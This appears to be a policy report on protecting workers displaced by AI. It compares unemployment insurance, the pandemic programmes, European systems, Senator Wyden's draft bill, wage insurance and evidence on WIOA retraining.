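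Unemployment insurance suits the clerk best, yet on average it replaces only a fifth of the pay that clerks like her lose. If she claims and is paid in a 26-week state, she gets back about 35% of her lost pay. The average is lower because four in ten such clerks receive nothing. It would rise to 31% if every eligible clerk claimed, but only to 25% if the replacement rate were raised to 50%. Helping clerks apply can therefore raise the average more than increasing the benefit. Neither change would make up for lower pay in her next job, which wage insurance is meant to address.

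Higher benefits or better application forms would not change the zeros for the care worker and the translator. If the translator also had a part-time payroll job and lost it, she might be able to claim, but the benefit would depend only on that wage. The shop worker's 5% allows for states that accept an unusual reason for leaving a job. That may still be too high, since a full-time student also has to show that he is available for work.

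### What happened when Congress added pandemic programmes

Congress extended unemployment benefits to freelancers in 2020. When Covid-19 closed businesses, weekly new claims jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record. Congress responded with extra weeks of benefits, a supplement of $600 a week and a new scheme, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. The Century Foundation's *About the Data* lists the groups this scheme newly covered, including independent contractors, other self-employed people, students, and people who could not prove their income for the previous year.

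The programmes paid a total of $850 billion to 53 million people, according to Evermore's 2026 brief for the National Employment Law Project, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth reports that the overall recipiency rate rose as high as 88%, though it reached 90% in California and only 25% in Florida. When 16 states ended the expanded benefits early, in mid-2021, financial hardship and depression rose among the affected workers, according to a study by Juhyun Bae described in The Regulatory Review. Lawmakers can therefore reverse the exclusion of the self-employed, but doing so costs money.

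The speed of the expansion caused much of the trouble. Nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020, and some workers waited months for their money. By May, criminal gangs were filing large numbers of false claims under the new schemes, and some states paused all payments while they worked out how to block the fraud. Researchers at the Bipartisan Policy Center estimate that thieves took at least $100 billion. In early 2021, tens of thousands of people received tax forms for benefits that someone else had collected in their names.

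Honest claimants also received demands for repayment. Several states had asked people only once whether they were unemployed because of Covid-19. In autumn 2020 the federal government told those states that they needed a reason for every week, so officials had to go back and ask. They had to treat anyone who did not reply as overpaid, even if the request had never arrived.

Short deadlines made things worse. President Trump announced a separate weekly supplement on 8 August 2020, and its money ran out on 5 September, before half the states had started paying it. In late November, people were still claiming 20.6 million weeks of benefit across all programmes, according to the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Data* (2020), and millions of people were due to lose all their benefits at the end of December. Congress agreed an extension just in time, but payments still paused while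 states reprogrammed their systems. The extension added $100 a week for people who had some payroll income but earned mostly from self-employment, though some states signed up to pay this and never did.

Evermore concludes that governments should repair the ordinary programme before the next crisis, because adding emergency schemes to a weak system repeats these failures. Better software and more staff would have prevented many of the delays, but it would still have been hard to check a freelancer's loss when no employer could confirm it. A scheme for people who lose work to AI would face the same problem with the translator, whose clients still send her some work and don't have to explain why they send less.

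### How Germany and Denmark insure workers

Other countries have made different choices about who can join, how long benefits last and what happens to people who resign.

| | United States | Germany | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Covered automatically | Covered automatically in most jobs | Covered if they join an unemployment fund |
| Benefit | Under 40% of pay on average | 60% of previous net pay, or 67% with children | Up to 90% of previous pay, below a fairly low cap |
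| Maximum duration | 12 to 30 weeks by state | 6 to 24 months by work history and age; 12 months for people under 50 | 2 years within a 3-year period |
| Self-employed | Generally excluded | Can opt in if recently insured | Can join a fund |
| After resigning without good cause | Usually no benefit | Benefit suspended for up to 12 weeks, and total entitlement cut | Benefit suspended for 3 weeks |

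The clerk would do much better in either European country. A 30-week search would fall within Denmark's time limit, and within Germany's if she had worked steadily for two years. Because Denmark caps the benefit, many full-time workers get well under 90% of their old pay, but payments last long enough for a serious search. Danish funds also pay a lower benefit to new graduates who join soon after finishing their course, so unemployment insurance does not have to require a work history.

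Freelancers also do better, within limits. A German freelancer has to opt in soon after starting out and must usually have been insured as an employee beforehand, so someone who has never held a regular job usually cannot join. A Danish freelancer can join a fund but usually has to close the business to claim full benefit, so the translator would have to give up the few remaining clients. Both countries require a date on which the work stopped, much like a dismissal, so neither insures a gradual fall in orders.

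The care worker gets nothing in any of the three countries while he keeps his job and his hours. Any unemployment insurance has this gap, whereas short benefits, low take-up and the total exclusion of freelancers are American policy choices. Long-lasting benefits also don't give workers the skills they lack. After the pandemic, some Nordic countries had high unemployment alongside record vacancies, according to work by the Swedish economist Anders Forslund that The Regulatory Review summarises. He recommends more vocational training and subsidised jobs.

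### The case for ordinary insurance

Ordinary unemployment insurance has a large practical advantage over any scheme reserved for people who lost their jobs to AI, because nobody has to prove that AI was responsible. Hyman and colleagues had detailed claims data and still could not separate AI's effect from the end of a hiring boom. An official with only a claim form and a former employer's account would have even less evidence. Employers could also describe the same layoff as "AI-driven" or as cost-cutting, depending on which label suited them.

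The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, published in October 2026, lists difficult eligibility criteria among the problems with a separate AI unemployment programme. A clerk who loses their job because their employer bought invoice software has the same rent to pay as one whose employer went bankrupt, but a separate programme would have to treat them differently. It would also lead to appeals where it was unclear whether AI had caused the job loss.

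Unemployment insurance also supports the local economy. The National Employment Law Project's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* estimates that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity, though the effect is probably smaller when the economy is near full employment. Equitable Growth cites research on Californian records from 2000 to 2020 that found little harm to the supply of labour, despite the common objection that benefits discourage people from taking jobs. However, California's $450 maximum is modest for well-paid workers, and a much more generous benefit might have a larger effect.

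Unemployment insurance already has tax collection, wage records and claims offices in every state, though some of the software is outdated. A new scheme would need its own staff and rules, and Congress might have to keep renewing it. In December 2020, millions of freelancers depended on Congress to renew their temporary benefits, while regular unemployment benefits had no expiry date.

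## Redesigning benefits for lost jobs and lower pay

Anyone who redesigns unemployment benefits with AI in mind has to make five choices:

1. Who can claim?
2. How much does the benefit pay?
3. How long do payments last?
4. Does lower pay in the next job count as a loss?
5. Must the claimant show that AI caused the loss?

American unemployment insurance is narrow on the first four but broader on the fifth, because claimants don't have to show that a particular technology cost them their job.

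Changing only one of these rules can leave many people no better off. A higher weekly benefit does not help a freelance translator who cannot claim it, and extra weeks of benefits do not help an office clerk who has already accepted a worse-paid job. Several proposals published in October 2026 would change different parts of the system.

### Senator Wyden's minimum standards

On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). His co-sponsors are Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren, all Democrats. The draft expands his earlier *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025). States would still run unemployment insurance but would have to meet new federal minimums, most of the main ones by January 2028.

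Some of the changes would let more employees qualify. States would have to count earnings from the most recently completed quarter, which many normally skip, if a worker needed them to qualify. Someone who started a first job in April and lost it in October would then have two quarters of earnings counted instead of one. States would also have to look back at least another year for people who earned too little because of illness, a new baby or caring for a relative. And states could no longer refuse someone just for seeking part-time work of at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever is less.

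The bill would create a jobseeker's allowance for people who remain outside regular insurance, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). An earlier version set the allowance at $250 a week and opened it to self-employed people and new entrants to the labour market (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). With a flat payment, officials would not have to work out how much a freelancer used to earn, a task that caused trouble during the pandemic. They would still have to decide whether she is unemployed. The translator has a few clients left, so she might have to lose them before she could claim.

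The largest change is to the weekly amount. For each claimant, the state would have to pay at least:

Weekly benefit = 75% of earnings in the best quarter ÷ 13, up to the state's maximum

The maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. A clerk who earned a steady $800 a week would receive $600. For a software developer who earned $2,000 a week, the formula gives $1,500, but a state with an average weekly wage of $1,500 could cap the benefit at $1,000. That is half the developer's former pay and more than twice California's current maximum of $450.

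Using the best quarter favours people with uneven earnings. Someone who earned $13,000 in one quarter and $6,500 in each of the other three averaged $625 a week over the year, but would receive $750 a week under the formula if the state's maximum allows it. Seasonal workers could therefore receive more in benefits than they earned in an average week.

*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and allow payments to last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%. The national rate was last that high in July 2020 and is now 4.0%, so the longer limit would not help people who lose their jobs in a labour market like today's.

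In a state that now offers 12 weeks of benefits, minimums of a 75% replacement rate and 26 weeks would raise the average share of lost pay that insurance replaces for workers like the clerk from about 9% to 38%. Both figures assume a 30-week job search and a 58% chance that a worker is eligible and claims. If every eligible worker claimed, the share would rise to 59%.

A benefit that replaces three-quarters of pay may also lead some people to search for longer. Some longer searches end in better jobs, but they would add to the cost. Even without longer searches, raising the average replacement rate from 40% to 75% could nearly double spending on benefits, although the caps would limit the increase somewhat.

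### Support during retraining

The bill also includes Transition Wages, a programme for workers who retrain after AI or other technology displaces them. Blake reports that they could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support, and cites the newspaper *Roll Call* for the claim that income support could last up to two years. The two-year figure may include other benefits. A separate pilot would help with tuition.

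This would fix a weakness in the current retraining system, which pays for courses but gives people little to live on. A clerk who starts a nine-month bookkeeping course after two months of searching needs about 48 weeks of income. A 26-week benefit would run out about halfway through the course, and another 26 weeks would cover the rest. But the shop worker who wants to change occupation before his prospects get worse might gain nothing, because technology has not displaced him.

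The bill would also help people who find part-time work while they look for more. They could claim for any week in which they earned less than their weekly benefit, and states would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of that benefit. Suppose the clerk's benefit is $600 and she finds shifts that pay $300. The state would ignore the first $200. If it deducted the other $100 in full, it would pay her $500, for a total income of $800. This would make part-time work worthwhile during a search. The rule would not help her if she took a full-time job at lower pay, because she would no longer be unemployed.

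Congress has not passed any of this. The Senate Finance Committee calls the bill draft legislation, and the published text has no bill number. It would have to pass a Republican-controlled committee, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Most rival bills are narrower. Many would create training programmes for workers whose jobs disappear, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

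### Benefits run by unions

Wyden's minimums would do little for eligible people who never apply. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, the Columbia professor who has studied how employers contest claims, proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) that the government authorise labour unions to run a revamped system of unemployment benefits and retraining.

He argues that American workers used to have two defences against new technology. Unions gave them a say in how employers used it, and the safety net supported them while they retrained and looked for work. Both have weakened since the mid-twentieth century. Union-run insurance is meant to strengthen both, because people who came for benefits or a course would deal with a union and might organise at their next workplace.

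Former union members apply for benefits at a higher rate, which is some evidence for the plan. A union may also know which local employers are hiring and which courses they respect. But people who join unions may differ from other workers in ways that make them more likely to claim, so the gap does not show how many more people would apply if unions ran the system for everyone.

Unions in Belgium pay unemployment benefits to their members, and many of the unemployment funds in Denmark, Sweden and Finland have close ties to unions. Union membership is high in these countries, and researchers often attribute this partly to the insurance funds. But when Sweden sharply raised the fees for its funds in 2007, hundreds of thousands of people left them, and union membership fell too.

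The United States would start from a much weaker position, since only about one employee in ten belongs to a union. Most claimants would come from workplaces where no union has members, and a union would need staff, software and protection against fraud before it could pay them. The government would also have to make sure non-members received equal treatment. Republicans and many employers would probably object to giving unions a public role that helps them recruit, so the plan may be harder to pass than a simple increase in benefits.

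### When the next job pays less

Unemployment insurance normally ends when a claimant starts a new full-time job, even if it pays far less than the old one. For many displaced workers, the lower pay costs more than the weeks without work. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in large job cuts at their firms. About six years later, these workers' earnings were still about 25% below the expected level.

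Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. It appeals to people who worry about the cost of long job searches, because workers receive it only after they are back at work. In Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024), the journalist Chris Farrell recommends it mainly as a way to help lower-income workers move quickly into new jobs.

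The United States ran wage insurance for about two decades as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports or to production moving abroad. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Its wage insurance covered people aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total.

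Suppose a 55-year-old clerk earned $48,000 before losing her job and now earns $38,000. The scheme pays her half of the difference, $5,000 a year, which brings her income to $43,000 in each of the first two years. By then she has received $10,000, the most the scheme allows. In the third year her income falls to $38,000, unless she has had a raise. The table compares her with three other workers of the same age.

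| Old pay | New pay | Pay lost over two years | Wage insurance | Share of loss replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $44,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| $48,000 | $38,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| $75,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | 17% |
| $100,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 | $0 | 0% |

The rule works well for moderate falls in modest wages. It does much less for people who lose well-paid office jobs, including many in occupations with high AI exposure. Payments also end after two years, so if the clerk's pay stayed $10,000 lower for ten years, she would lose $100,000 and get back $10,000.

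The formula also halves the value of a raise while the clerk receives wage insurance. The insurance covers half the gap between her old and new pay, so if her employer raises her pay by $2,000, her payment falls by $1,000 and her income rises by $1,000 before tax. An employer who knows about the scheme might offer her less, expecting the government to cover half the difference. Replacing a larger share of the loss would protect workers better, but it would make both problems worse.

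### Does wage insurance help people back to work?

The age limit allowed researchers to test the American scheme. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive linked Trade Adjustment Assistance records to Census Bureau data on jobs and earnings. They compared workers who were old enough for wage insurance when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Since the younger workers could still use the programme's training and income support, the comparison isolates what wage insurance added.

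The eligible workers were more likely to have a job soon after being displaced, and they earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time out of work. The higher earnings matter because people could have rushed into bad jobs to collect the payment, lowering their long-run earnings. The researchers calculate that the scheme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions, because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw less in other benefits.

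An earlier trial in Canada was less encouraging. Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues describe it in *Testing a Re-Employment Incentive for Displaced Workers* (1999). Displaced workers were randomly selected for the offer of a supplement worth 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Only about one in five of those offered the supplement received it, because many found no job in time or found one that paid as well as their last. The offer slightly raised full-time employment and did little to reduce use of unemployment benefits.

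The Canadian offer was more generous than the American one, so a lack of generosity does not explain its weaker result. The two groups differed in age, industry and local job market. The American workers had lost their jobs to foreign competition, and many had worked in factories. Wage insurance may help most when people turn down lower-paid jobs because they expect to earn their old wage again. A 52-year-old machinist may do this, but a young web designer who already applies for jobs at any wage has less to gain apart from the payments themselves.

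AI could also put many people out of work at once. The American scheme was small, so each participant competed with few others in the scheme for jobs. If thousands of customer service workers in one city received wage insurance, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have got, and the government would save less. The same would happen if AI reduced hiring in most of the occupations they could move into, because wage insurance can make lower-paid jobs acceptable but doesn't create them.

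It might also discourage training. The clerk who takes a $38,000 job within a month gets two years of payments, but she may have given up a course that could have led to a $50,000 job. This risk is smaller for older workers, who have fewer years to benefit from a course. A scheme for 30-year-olds should probably let them train part-time without losing the payment.

### Proposals to extend wage insurance to AI

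Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has promoted wage insurance for years. His earlier proposal (Brookings, 2016) presented it as a policy that both parties might accept. The payment would rise with the size of the loss and would give laid-off workers a reason to stay in the labour force. It would also steady the economy in a downturn, as unemployment insurance does. In October 2026, he proposed "transition insurance", a costed plan for workers displaced by AI, in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026).

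The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist think tank, also argues for federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers, since retraining may not restore all their lost income. The plan would combine this insurance with a national minimum for unemployment benefits. This pairing is sensible because unemployment insurance would support workers while they search, and wage insurance would add to their pay if they accept a lower-paying job.

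If 500,000 people a year joined a wage insurance scheme and each received $8,000 over two years, the scheme would cost about $4 billion a year once running. Regular unemployment insurance paid out $34.4 billion in 2025. If each person also returned to work four weeks earlier, the government would save about $2,000 per person in unemployment benefits, at the current average of $492 a week. Those savings would total about $1 billion, or a quarter of the scheme's cost, before counting any extra tax they paid.

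Doubling the maximum payment, removing the age limit or admitting higher earners would all cost more. Admitting higher earners would be particularly expensive, because replacing half of a $30,000 fall in pay costs $15,000 a year. A government could limit the cost by insuring only the first $50,000 or so of previous pay, so that well-paid workers received something without taking most of the money.

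### Should benefits depend on proving that AI was the cause?

Some proposals would reserve help for people who lose work to AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) argues that the present system is badly out of date and that AI now threatens professions once thought safe, such as law, accounting and software engineering. A separate scheme could pay more, and for longer, than ordinary unemployment insurance because it would have fewer claimants. Supporters can also argue that a society that gains from AI owes something to the people who lose their jobs to it.

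Trade Adjustment Assistance also tied benefits to the cause of a job loss. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state official had to ask the Department of Labor to certify that trade had contributed to the job losses. Federal investigators looked at evidence such as imports of competing goods and purchases by the employer's customers. Certified workers could get training, extra income support and, if they were old enough, wage insurance. People who lost their jobs for other reasons had to rely on the ordinary programmes.

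The results were mixed. *Adjusting to Automation*, by Meyers and Besanko, reports that only 37% of participants who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for, and that the training often did not match the jobs available. Equitable Growth (2026) judges that American efforts to help people through past economic changes, especially the growth of trade, were largely unsuccessful, even though politicians and experts had discussed the risks. But training may still help people who end up in a different occupation. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found that workers who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who did not, though the yearly gain had faded by the end.

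Hyman could make that comparison because some federal investigators approved more petitions than others. The variation was unfair to workers, since two similar groups could receive different decisions depending on who handled the case. Investigators of AI layoffs would have even less evidence. Imports pass through customs and appear in trade statistics, but a firm can adopt a chatbot, stop replacing staff who leave and close a department a year later without recording that the events were connected.

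Even a fairly accurate test of whether AI caused a job loss would make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people lose their jobs, 300 of them because of AI, and investigators classify 80% of each group correctly. They would approve 240 of the 300 and turn away 60 who should have qualified. They would also approve 140 of the other 700, so more than a third of those approved would have lost their jobs for another reason.

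Deciding in advance which occupations to help would avoid investigating each case, but predictions about AI have often been wrong. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* uses radiology as an example. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Special subsidies for radiologists would have gone to people who didn't need them.

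The Economic Policy Institute concludes that governments should strengthen support for people who lose a job for any reason. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, object to both kinds of expansion. They argue that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions of people idle. Their warning applies most to long-lasting benefits paid only to people who stay out of work, and less to wage insurance, which got people back to work sooner in the American study.

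The case for one general system is stronger, mainly because a separate scheme would spend money and time establishing what caused a layoff, which doesn't affect what the worker needs. Supporters of a separate scheme are right that some displaced workers need more than a few months of benefits, but a government can identify those workers without knowing why they were laid off. The WIOA rules for displaced workers already include a test of whether someone is unlikely to return to their old industry or occupation, and a longer benefit during retraining could use the same test. It would then cover both a clerk replaced by invoice software and a miner whose pit has closed.

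Wyden's bill combines the two approaches. Insured workers would get higher benefits for longer regardless of why they lost their jobs, while Transition Wages would go to people displaced by technology. If Congress kept that condition, officials would have to determine why someone lost a job only when deciding on the additional support. Rejected applicants would still receive the ordinary benefit, so they would lose much less than if they were turned away by a scheme that offered the only decent payment.

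### The care worker who keeps his job

None of these proposals would pay anything to the care worker whose employer still uses paper forms. He has not lost his job, so he could not claim higher or longer unemployment benefits. Transition Wages would exclude him because no technology has displaced him. Wage insurance pays half the difference between a worker's old and new pay, and his pay has not changed.

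Extending wage insurance to missed raises would be impractical because officials could not work out what a worker would have earned with better AI tools. The Danish pay records suggest that there may not be any missed raises to insure yet.

Hertel-Fernandez's plan comes closest to helping him, because a stronger union might persuade the home to buy software that drafts care records and to let staff learn it in paid hours. The union would need to win members there, and the home would need the money. Unemployment insurance would help him only if he lost his job, and he would then be looking for work with no experience of the tools other homes use.

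## Choosing retraining that improves earnings

An office clerk who loses her job to invoice software may qualify for a publicly funded course, but she still has to choose between training as, say, a nurse, a truck driver or a data analyst. She might want higher pay, work that is harder to automate, or skill in using AI, and few courses offer all three. Nursing would move her away from the kind of work that invoice software can do, but she would probably use little AI. She would get plenty of practice with AI as a data analyst, but AI can already do many of that job's tasks.

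Many clerks could face this choice. In one version of *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimate that 6.1 million people, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, work in highly exposed occupations and would also find it hard to adapt if they lost their jobs. Clerical and administrative staff make up much of this group.

The findings of two recent studies of training under WIOA, the main US retraining law, seem to conflict. One finds that the programme rarely moves people into work that is safer from automation, while the other finds that training raises the pay of AI-exposed workers by thousands of dollars a year.

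### Where WIOA participants ended up

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed about 23 million participant records from WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023. People who took part more than once have a separate record for each period. Only about 5% of participants received any training. The others had lighter help, such as job matching and careers advice, so the overall results reflect that help more than training.

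Among participants with usable job codes, 45% returned to the same industry after the programme and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 1% of the records have an occupation code from both before and after the programme. Jacobs and Canedy suspect that areas with good records also tend to run better programmes.

The people who did train had most often been customer service representatives, cashiers and warehouse labourers beforehand. Afterwards, 16.1% drove heavy trucks, 5.2% were registered nurses, 4.8% were licensed practical nurses and 3.1% were medical assistants. The share working in food services fell from 8.9% to 5.7%.

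### Scoring pay and routine work together

Jacobs and Canedy built a "Retrainability Index" that combines changes in pay with changes in how routine a person's work is:

Score = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine cognitive work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

Routine cognitive work means repetitive mental tasks such as data entry, and routine manual work means repetitive physical tasks such as feeding a machine. Each component runs from −1 to 1. In the pay component, equal percentage changes count roughly equally, so a $500 raise counts for more when the starting wage is low. A score of zero means no change, and a positive score counts as an improvement.

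Suppose a cashier retrains as a medical assistant. Her pay component rises by 0.20, her routine cognitive work falls by 0.30 and her routine manual work rises by 0.10. Her score is 0.10 + 0.075 − 0.025, or 0.15. A second cashier moves to a better-paying shop and does the same tasks as before. His pay component also rises by 0.20, so his score is 0.10. Both count as successes, although the second cashier is no safer from automation than before.

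In the real data, most of the improvement comes from pay. The average pay component was 0.17 for people who trained and 0.10 for those who did not. For trainees, the routine cognitive component rose by 0.02 and the routine manual component by 0.06. Under Jacobs and Canedy's formula, a rise in either component means more routine work and lowers the score, though they describe these rises as modest improvements. The average trainee therefore moved into slightly more repetitive work, especially physical work, perhaps partly because many became truck drivers.

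The index measures exposure to older kinds of automation, so a data entry clerk who becomes a marketing writer could score well for leaving routine work even though the new job is more at risk from chatbots. Jacobs and Canedy chose it because AI had barely affected the labour market before 2023, and because a worker's exposure to AI does not show whether they gain or lose from it.

### Why trainees' pay might have risen anyway

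Among trainees, 61% had positive scores, compared with 58% of other participants. Jacobs and Canedy warn against attributing even this small difference to training.

The first concern is selection. The index leaves out people who dropped out and, because it requires pay records from after the programme, people who never found work. These omissions almost certainly make the programme look more successful than it was. Trainees also chose to apply, and may have been more determined to change jobs than people who did not.

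The second is recovery. People often enrol after an unusually bad period, when their earnings are likely to rise again with or without a course. Someone who normally earns $8,000 a quarter might lose hours, earn $4,000, take a course and then return to $8,000. A before-and-after comparison would show a $4,000 gain even though the course had no effect. Economists call the drop in earnings before training the Ashenfelter dip, after the economist who described it in 1978. It could matter a great deal here because trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before they entered the programme.

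To deal with these problems, Jacobs and Canedy matched each trainee with a similar participant who had not trained. The advantage disappeared, and trainees scored 0.009 lower than their matches. That difference is tiny. The matching was also imperfect, since the two groups still differed in age and many untrained participants served as a match more than once. Trainees' pay may still have risen, because more routine work could have offset the gain in the combined score.

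### Apprenticeships and other training with employers

Training linked to an employer had better results than ordinary courses. The table gives Jacobs and Canedy's figures for the main types, before any matching.

| Type of help | Share with a positive score | Average score | Average pay component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Training customised for an employer | 71% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
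| On-the-job training | 61% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Occupational skills course | 59% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| No training | 58% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Apprentices were among the most likely to improve their position, but their average gain in pay was no larger than that of people who had no training. They did better in the matched comparison of 1,483 pairs, scoring 0.038 higher than similar participants who were not apprentices. However, matching could not fully correct for the differences between apprentices and other participants. Apprentices were 28 on average, compared with about 37 for the others, and more of them already had a job when they entered the programme.

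An apprentice has an employer from the first day, which removes the risk of finishing a course and finding that nobody is hiring. But that employer must first judge the apprentice worth employing, and a 50-year-old clerk may struggle to find one who will. Apprenticeships also make up only about 2% of WIOA training.

Governments can create more training places if they pay for them. According to the news site Workshift, France more than doubled its apprenticeships to one million in five years, with a large subsidy for each apprentice and new industry councils. But most of the growth was in higher education, so it is weak evidence of whether employers would take on displaced clerks.

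### Larger gains for workers exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) studied the same US programme and reached a more hopeful conclusion. It compared people who took WIOA courses with similar people who asked for help but received only job-search assistance. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to about $3,000 between 2022 and 2024. Workers from less exposed occupations gained a lot throughout.

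Hyman and colleagues have revised the paper more than once. In one revision, they count 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024 and find slightly lower gains of $900 and $2,900. In both revisions, they attribute the increase mainly to trainees moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and to a lesser extent to the growth of courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

The original version, from August 2025, used data ending in 2023. Hyman and colleagues reported that exposed workers gained an average of about $1,470 a quarter in 2010 prices, which made their earnings about 14% higher than those of similar people who had only job-search help. Trainees aiming for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, or 29% less. The researchers thought gains were larger in recent years because of the tight labour market, since employers short of staff may take more notice of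 a new certificate. The revised paper puts more weight on the occupations that trainees moved into.

Both explanations could be right, because it is easier to switch to nursing when hospitals are short of nurses. American employers are now hiring slowly, so if the $3,000 gain depended on a shortage of workers, it may already have shrunk. But Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found some signs that training and job-search programmes work better when the labour market is weak, so economists disagree even on whether a weak labour market makes retraining more or less effective.

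In the 2025 version, the researchers matched each trainee with someone who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupation group and had a similar level of AI exposure. They also looked for a close match on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. They did not match people on past earnings, but the two groups had earned similar amounts before the programme, which makes the comparison more believable.

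A caseworker has to approve each person for training, which Hyman and colleagues see as a partial substitute for random selection. This approval could also bias the results, since caseworkers may approve the applicants who seem most likely to succeed. Another weakness is that only 22% of training records had complete occupation codes, and the analysis used 108,215 of about 1.6 million. The researchers found that people with and without codes were broadly similar.

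Whether a long course is worth taking depends on how much it raises earnings. Suppose the clerk could get a job at $700 a week without training, and a 39-week course delays her return to work by 39 weeks. Before counting any benefits, she gives up $27,300 in pay. If the course then adds $3,000 a quarter to her earnings, she makes this up in a little over two years. At $1,000 a quarter she needs almost seven years, so she has time to recover the pay if she is 35 but may not if she is 62. The 2025 version covers only the first three quarters after trainees finished, so it is not clear that either gain would last long enough.

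### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Jacobs and Canedy's main results cover everyone in the programme, about 95% of whom had no training. Hyman and colleagues examine how much trainees gained compared with people who had only job-search help. A programme can help the few who take a course without improving outcomes for most participants.

The two studies also measure different kinds of exposure. If a customer service representative became a truck driver and earned more, Hyman and colleagues would record higher pay and a move into work that is less exposed to AI. Jacobs and Canedy would also record higher pay, but their score could fall if driving involved more routine physical tasks. Both could be right, because the worker would be safer from chatbots but perhaps more at risk from self-driving trucks.

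The two studies mainly disagree about how much of the rise in pay the training caused. Jacobs and Canedy attribute much of it to recovery from a bad year. Hyman and colleagues still find a gain when they compare trainees with similar job seekers whose earnings had followed a similar path. Hyman and colleagues have stronger evidence on pay because they estimate it separately, whereas Jacobs and Canedy's matched estimate combines pay with routine work. But neither study selected trainees at random.

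In each of the studies, few participants move up into work that makes heavy use of AI. In the 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues found that trainees from only three broad occupation groups moved into more AI-exposed work than their matches did. Legal occupations, which include many paralegals, ranked first. Results were better for narrower occupations. In 25% to 40% of them, the average trainee moved to work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI.

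### Better pay in jobs without AI

If the gains come mainly from moving into less exposed occupations, successful retraining may increase the number of people in AI-poor sectors. A former customer service representative who becomes a practical nurse may earn more and worry less about automation, but she will probably work somewhere with few AI tools. By Lin's argument, she would miss the practice with those tools that makes other workers more productive each year.

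Most displaced workers should probably put higher pay ahead of AI skills when choosing a course. An extra $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, while the Danish pay records showed no measurable loss up to the end of 2024 for people who did not use chatbots. A worker who takes an AI course that leads to lower pay accepts a certain loss to avoid one that may never happen.

A job with low exposure to AI can still be a poor one, however. Jacobs and Canedy cite work by the economist David Deming suggesting that about 40% of WIOA participants end up in low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, with little chance of promotion. A registered nurse and a nursing assistant may both work on a ward with no AI, but the nurse has a licence, a much higher wage and a path to more senior jobs. A job centre that counted both as successful moves into health care would miss these differences, which matter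 most to the trainee.

Some courses could also teach AI skills alongside a qualification that leads to better pay. A nursing student, for example, could learn to check records drafted by AI while still earning a nursing licence. Employers that don't yet use AI may value this skill. In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey of businesses, reported by Liberty Street Economics, roughly a third of the firms that had not adopted AI said they lacked staff with the technical skills to use it well. A recruit who knew how to use AI might help such an employer start, though the employer would still have to buy the software.

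### Randomised trials of training

When a trial offers training to people at random, differences in who chooses to enrol don't bias the comparison. The largest American trial of this kind tested services under the Workforce Investment Act, which WIOA replaced. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The trial divided about 35,000 people in 28 local areas into three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and the third could get both and apply for money to pay for training.

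Over the next 30 months, people with access to one-to-one help earned more than those who had only basic services. Adding access to training money did not raise earnings or employment further. This is disappointing because the present programme pays for training in much the same way.

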